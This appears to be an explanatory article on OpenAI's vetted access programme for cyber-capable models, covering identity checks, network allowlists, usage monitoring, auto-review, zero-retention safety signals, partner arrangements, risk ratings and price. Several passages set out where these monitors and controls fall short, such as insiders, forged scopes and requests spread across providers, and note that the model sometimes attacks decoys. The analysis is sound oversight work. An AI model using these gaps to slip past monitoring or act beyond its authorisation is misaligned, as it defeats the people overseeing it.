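Suppose the picture-preview company wants its in-house security team to use GPT-6 Cyber. It has to apply for Daybreak Red as an organisation, because OpenAI doesn't take Red applications from individuals, though a few have access as exceptions. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the company fills in a form, and Persona, an identity-verification firm, emails the company's contact to confirm that the business is genuine. OpenAI then checks whether the company is eligible and suitable. Buying other OpenAI products doesn't guarantee approval. Red approval covers GPT-5.6-Cyber, but the company needs a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

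These checks should stop an intruder who invents a company. They do much less about a genuine company with one dishonest employee.

The company also makes legal statements about its use and accepts a policy against cyber abuse. The policy prohibits breaking into systems without permission and acting "in excess of granted authorization", so an honest tester could be in breach if their agent logs in to a payroll system outside the authorized scope. These commitments don't block commands, but a breach gives OpenAI clear grounds for ending access.

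The company must enforce single sign-on, which means staff log in through its own central system, so closing one account ends a departing tester's access. By default, programs that call GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's API must also send their requests from network addresses on an approved list. A stolen API key won't work from any other address, but an intruder who controls a computer inside the company can still use it, because that computer's requests come from an approved address.

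Such an intruder could do a lot in a short time. In September OpenAI allowed even the lowest usage tier 500,000 tokens a minute on Daybreak Red, or 30 million an hour. The invented $1,200 test of the preview service used 52 million tokens, so an intruder who went unnoticed for an hour could use enough tokens for more than half of a test that size.

The Daybreak controls are off by default, even after approval. An owner turns them on for particular staff or for an internal project, and people who sign in to Codex with ChatGPT must also turn Daybreak on before making a request. This prevents the company's other employees, and the software its customers use, from getting the reduced safeguards by accident. OpenAI suggests testing the setup by asking for a local exploit of the same React flaw it used as an example in May. A refusal doesn't prove that the setup is wrong, since OpenAI warns that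 the model may still refuse approved users' requests and that systems outside the model may block them.

The team may then test systems that the company owns or has explicit permission to test. It may not resell its access or build it into a product. OpenAI can cut off a customer that breaks these rules, but the customer keeps any exploits the model has already written.

### Watching the work

OpenAI monitors approved users after they log in because they can still do things they aren't authorised to do. International Business Times Australia reports that GPT-6 Cyber came with monitoring specific to security tasks and checks on whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

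A check of this kind could flag the payroll login if it had the written scope to compare with the agent's commands. It would still miss a forged permission or a mistake in the scope itself, such as a mistyped address.

Codex has a further check, called auto-review, which examines actions that need extra permissions before they run and can block those likely to be destructive. In August OpenAI strongly encouraged Daybreak customers to use it but didn't require it. Organisations can also adjust the review policy, so their protection depends partly on their own settings. Auto-review doesn't cover what an agent does within the permissions it already has, so it examines little if a tester gives the agent broad permissions at the start.

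These outer checks matter even for GPT-6 Cyber, which has a low rate of attacks on decoys. The Vanguard USA reports that the model's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, so the low rate may partly reflect practice on a similar situation, and the model could be less restrained in other situations.

OpenAI also limits requests that could cause severe harm to critical infrastructure and essential services, even from approved users. This could stop someone with a stolen account from getting help with an attack on a power plant's controls. It is less likely to catch a request about a flaw in an ordinary database that a hospital runs, because the request need not mention the hospital. The limits may also hinder people who defend infrastructure, such as those at Dragos, whose requests must have looked much like a saboteur's when they tested models in the company's mock power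 plant.

### Monitoring without keeping the data

Penetration testers have good reason not to want their conversations stored, since the logs describe flaws that the client hasn't fixed yet. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's safety systems for these customers had looked at each interaction separately, while some serious risks show up only across several.

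An intruder might ask in one conversation how a previewer reads files, in another for a picture that crashes it, and in a third for a way to keep a program running after a restart. An ordinary engineer could make any one of these requests, but together they look more like a break-in.

Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in August, is meant to find such patterns. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) says the system looks across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that, according to OpenAI, its staff never see the content. OpenAI now generally requires the system for GPT-6 Cyber projects that have zero data retention.

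Monitoring is difficult because honest testers and intruders ask for many of the same things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that authorised testers run 10,000 tasks a day and intruders run 10. A monitor that flags 90% of the intruders' tasks and 1% of the testers' would raise nine true alarms and 100 false ones, so about 8% of its alarms would be real. A reviewer who could read the conversations might clear many of the false alarms quickly. A reviewer who sees only a signal would probably have to ask the customer, which takes longer. Private Safety Processing also can't connect an intruder's requests to OpenAI with those the same intruder sends to another company's model.

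By contrast, Axios reported in August that Anthropic kept business customers' data for 30 days if they wanted to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Investigators can learn far more from a full record than from a signal, but the record would also be valuable to anyone who stole it. Anthropic has since moved to soften the rule with its planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which companies with zero-retention policies would keep the data on their own servers or with particular cloud providers.

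OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict who can use their most cyber-capable configurations. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* groups OpenAI's Daybreak with Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Google's release of Flash Cyber to vetted defenders, and concludes that what businesses can buy off the shelf is a step behind what the developers have. OpenAI has published the most detailed account of how applicants qualify for access, while Futurum Group says only that Google vets defenders.

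### What Daybreak Blue leaves out

An individual researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue. The applicant needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and must give up password sign-in. A fake login page can capture a password but can't use a security key to sign in to the real site. Malicious software on the researcher's computer could still use the account after a genuine login. Someone who loses every key can start recovery with a saved code but must wait 48 hours, which presumably gives the real owner time to notice an attempted takeover.

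Blue no longer relaxes the safeguards on all of OpenAI's general-purpose models. The table shows the position in late November, according to OpenAI's overview of the programme.

| Model | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
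| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | All approved organisations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval |

A Blue user who chooses Astra therefore gets the same safeguards as the public. When OpenAI ran RemoteExploitBench, Astra with Blue refused every task. If Blue users already had the public safeguards then, the result compares GPT-6 Cyber with the public version of Astra. It doesn't show what Astra would do for a Red customer.

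Red customers can also use Astra with reduced refusals, which makes it the most relevant alternative to GPT-6 Cyber for a penetration tester. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to offer vetted teams a version of Astra designed to refuse fewer legitimate requests. API customers get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol by changing a setting while keeping the same model name, so OpenAI can evidently offer two behaviours under one name, though it may send those requests to a separately trained copy. Running OpenAI's advanced requests on Astra with Red access would show how much further GPT-6 Cyber reduces refusals.

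### When the client never touches the model

The preview company could hire an outside firm instead of applying itself, but ordinary Red approval wouldn't cover that firm's work. OpenAI restricts that approval to internal use, which excludes "externally offered security services." A firm that sells penetration tests needs the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program.

Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* names 16 partners. Nine are security and services firms, including SpecterOps, NCC Group, IBM and KPMG, and seven are technology companies, including CrowdStrike, Cisco and Cloudflare. The partner uses the Blue or Red models on the client's systems and gives the client the results, so the client has no model access to leak. Milan Patel of the security company Sophos, one of the partners, said this brings "frontier-grade defense at scale" to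 organisations that can't deploy the models themselves. That is a fair argument for a company with no security specialists, which would struggle to judge a model's findings anyway.

The arrangement also concentrates risk, because a partner may work inside many clients' networks. An intruder who took over its account could gain both a permissive model and a list of weaknesses to use it on. Help Net Security reports that safeguards vary by engagement and can include defined scopes, logging and human oversight. A client that wants to know what the agent accessed should therefore ask for access to the logs as a term of the contract.

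### What the High and Critical ratings mean

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. Under the criteria in OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, a model can rate High by developing working remote exploits for zero-days. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the Critical level, which requires a model to work more independently and more broadly, for example by exploiting new flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

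A higher rating changes how OpenAI handles a model even before release. When OpenAI decided in August that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, it restricted the networks and tools available in tests, tightened security around the weights and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new rules. It also set monitors to read the chain of thought in all of Astra's agentic work, including during training, and to call in security staff to interrupt high-risk activity.

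The ratings are too coarse to measure the effect of specialised training. GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed Sol on some of the tasks OpenAI trained it for, but both are rated High. GPT-6 Cyber and Astra are both rated Critical.

The rating also does not determine who may use a model. OpenAI released Astra broadly but restricts GPT-6 Cyber, although both are rated Critical. The models differ in what they will do for an unvetted user. The Next Web reports that the public version of Astra refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, and that safety systems can pause or stop work that looks like offensive cyber activity. OpenAI is relying on these refusals and safety systems to make a broad release acceptable, so a reliable jailbreak of Astra would undermine the reason for treating the two models differently.

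### Price and availability

C5N reported that GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens. In late November the model still required separate approval, although OpenAI had planned to open it to all Red customers within weeks of the launch. Organisations with access can use it in Codex or through the API. On Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI still listed GPT-5.6-Cyber as the Red model in late November.

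The older GPT-5.5-Cyber is open only to customers who already have it, and OpenAI will remove it from the API on 1 February 2027. GPT-6.2 Cyber, which OpenAI announced in December, is in early access and has no published price.

### Objections to restricted access

The complaint that Blue's limits leave researchers behind attackers with open-weight models has some merit, because Blue users who want reduced refusals have to use GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna or an older model instead of Astra or the GPT-6.2 models. But OpenAI says it is working to offer reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users, and much of the work it recommends Blue for doesn't require an exploit.

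That reply doesn't help an independent researcher who does need exploits and can't apply for Red. If open-weight models are only months behind, as AISI estimates, restricting Astra gives defenders a little time, and that time is less useful if many of them don't have access.

Smaller teams may be shut out for other reasons. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* notes that applicants must be willing to share extended personal information, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. A Red customer also needs single sign-on and somebody to run it. OpenAI has a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential-service providers with limited resources. The Vanguard USA cites the electrical grid and water systems as examples of what the programme should protect.

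A billion dollars spent entirely on GPT-6 Cyber at list price would pay for more than 800,000 tests at $1,200 each, the figure from the earlier example. A small water company is then more likely to lack staff who can set a scope, supervise the agent and fix what it finds than money for tests. A partner could supply some of those staff. The volunteers who maintain the picture library are not an agency or an essential service, but OpenAI has separately committed $17 million in credits and direct support to open-source security.

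Vetting can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply. This suggests that some people had been approved without a proper check, though OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone misused the access. A wrongly approved Blue account can do only limited damage, since Sol with Blue completed only 2% of the advanced requests. The same fault in Red's checks would be much more serious, which is a good reason for Red's extra approval and network restrictions.

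Even perfect vetting wouldn't get flaws fixed. By 11 August, Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for open-source maintainers, had reported 858 findings across 41 projects. It had produced 263 patches, fewer than one for every three findings, and maintainers had accepted 143, equal to about a sixth of the findings. The other five-sixths weren't all unpatched flaws, because some findings were probably wrong or duplicates, one patch can fix several flaws, and recent patches may still have been waiting for review.

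Giving more testers access to GPT-6 Cyber would first increase the number of findings. To reduce the work this creates for volunteer maintainers, OpenAI sends patches with its reports, as it did with its 304 critical Linux findings, and pays for expert review before anything reaches them. The maintainers still have to decide whether each change is safe to merge. Another maintainer would help the picture library more than another team with access to the model.
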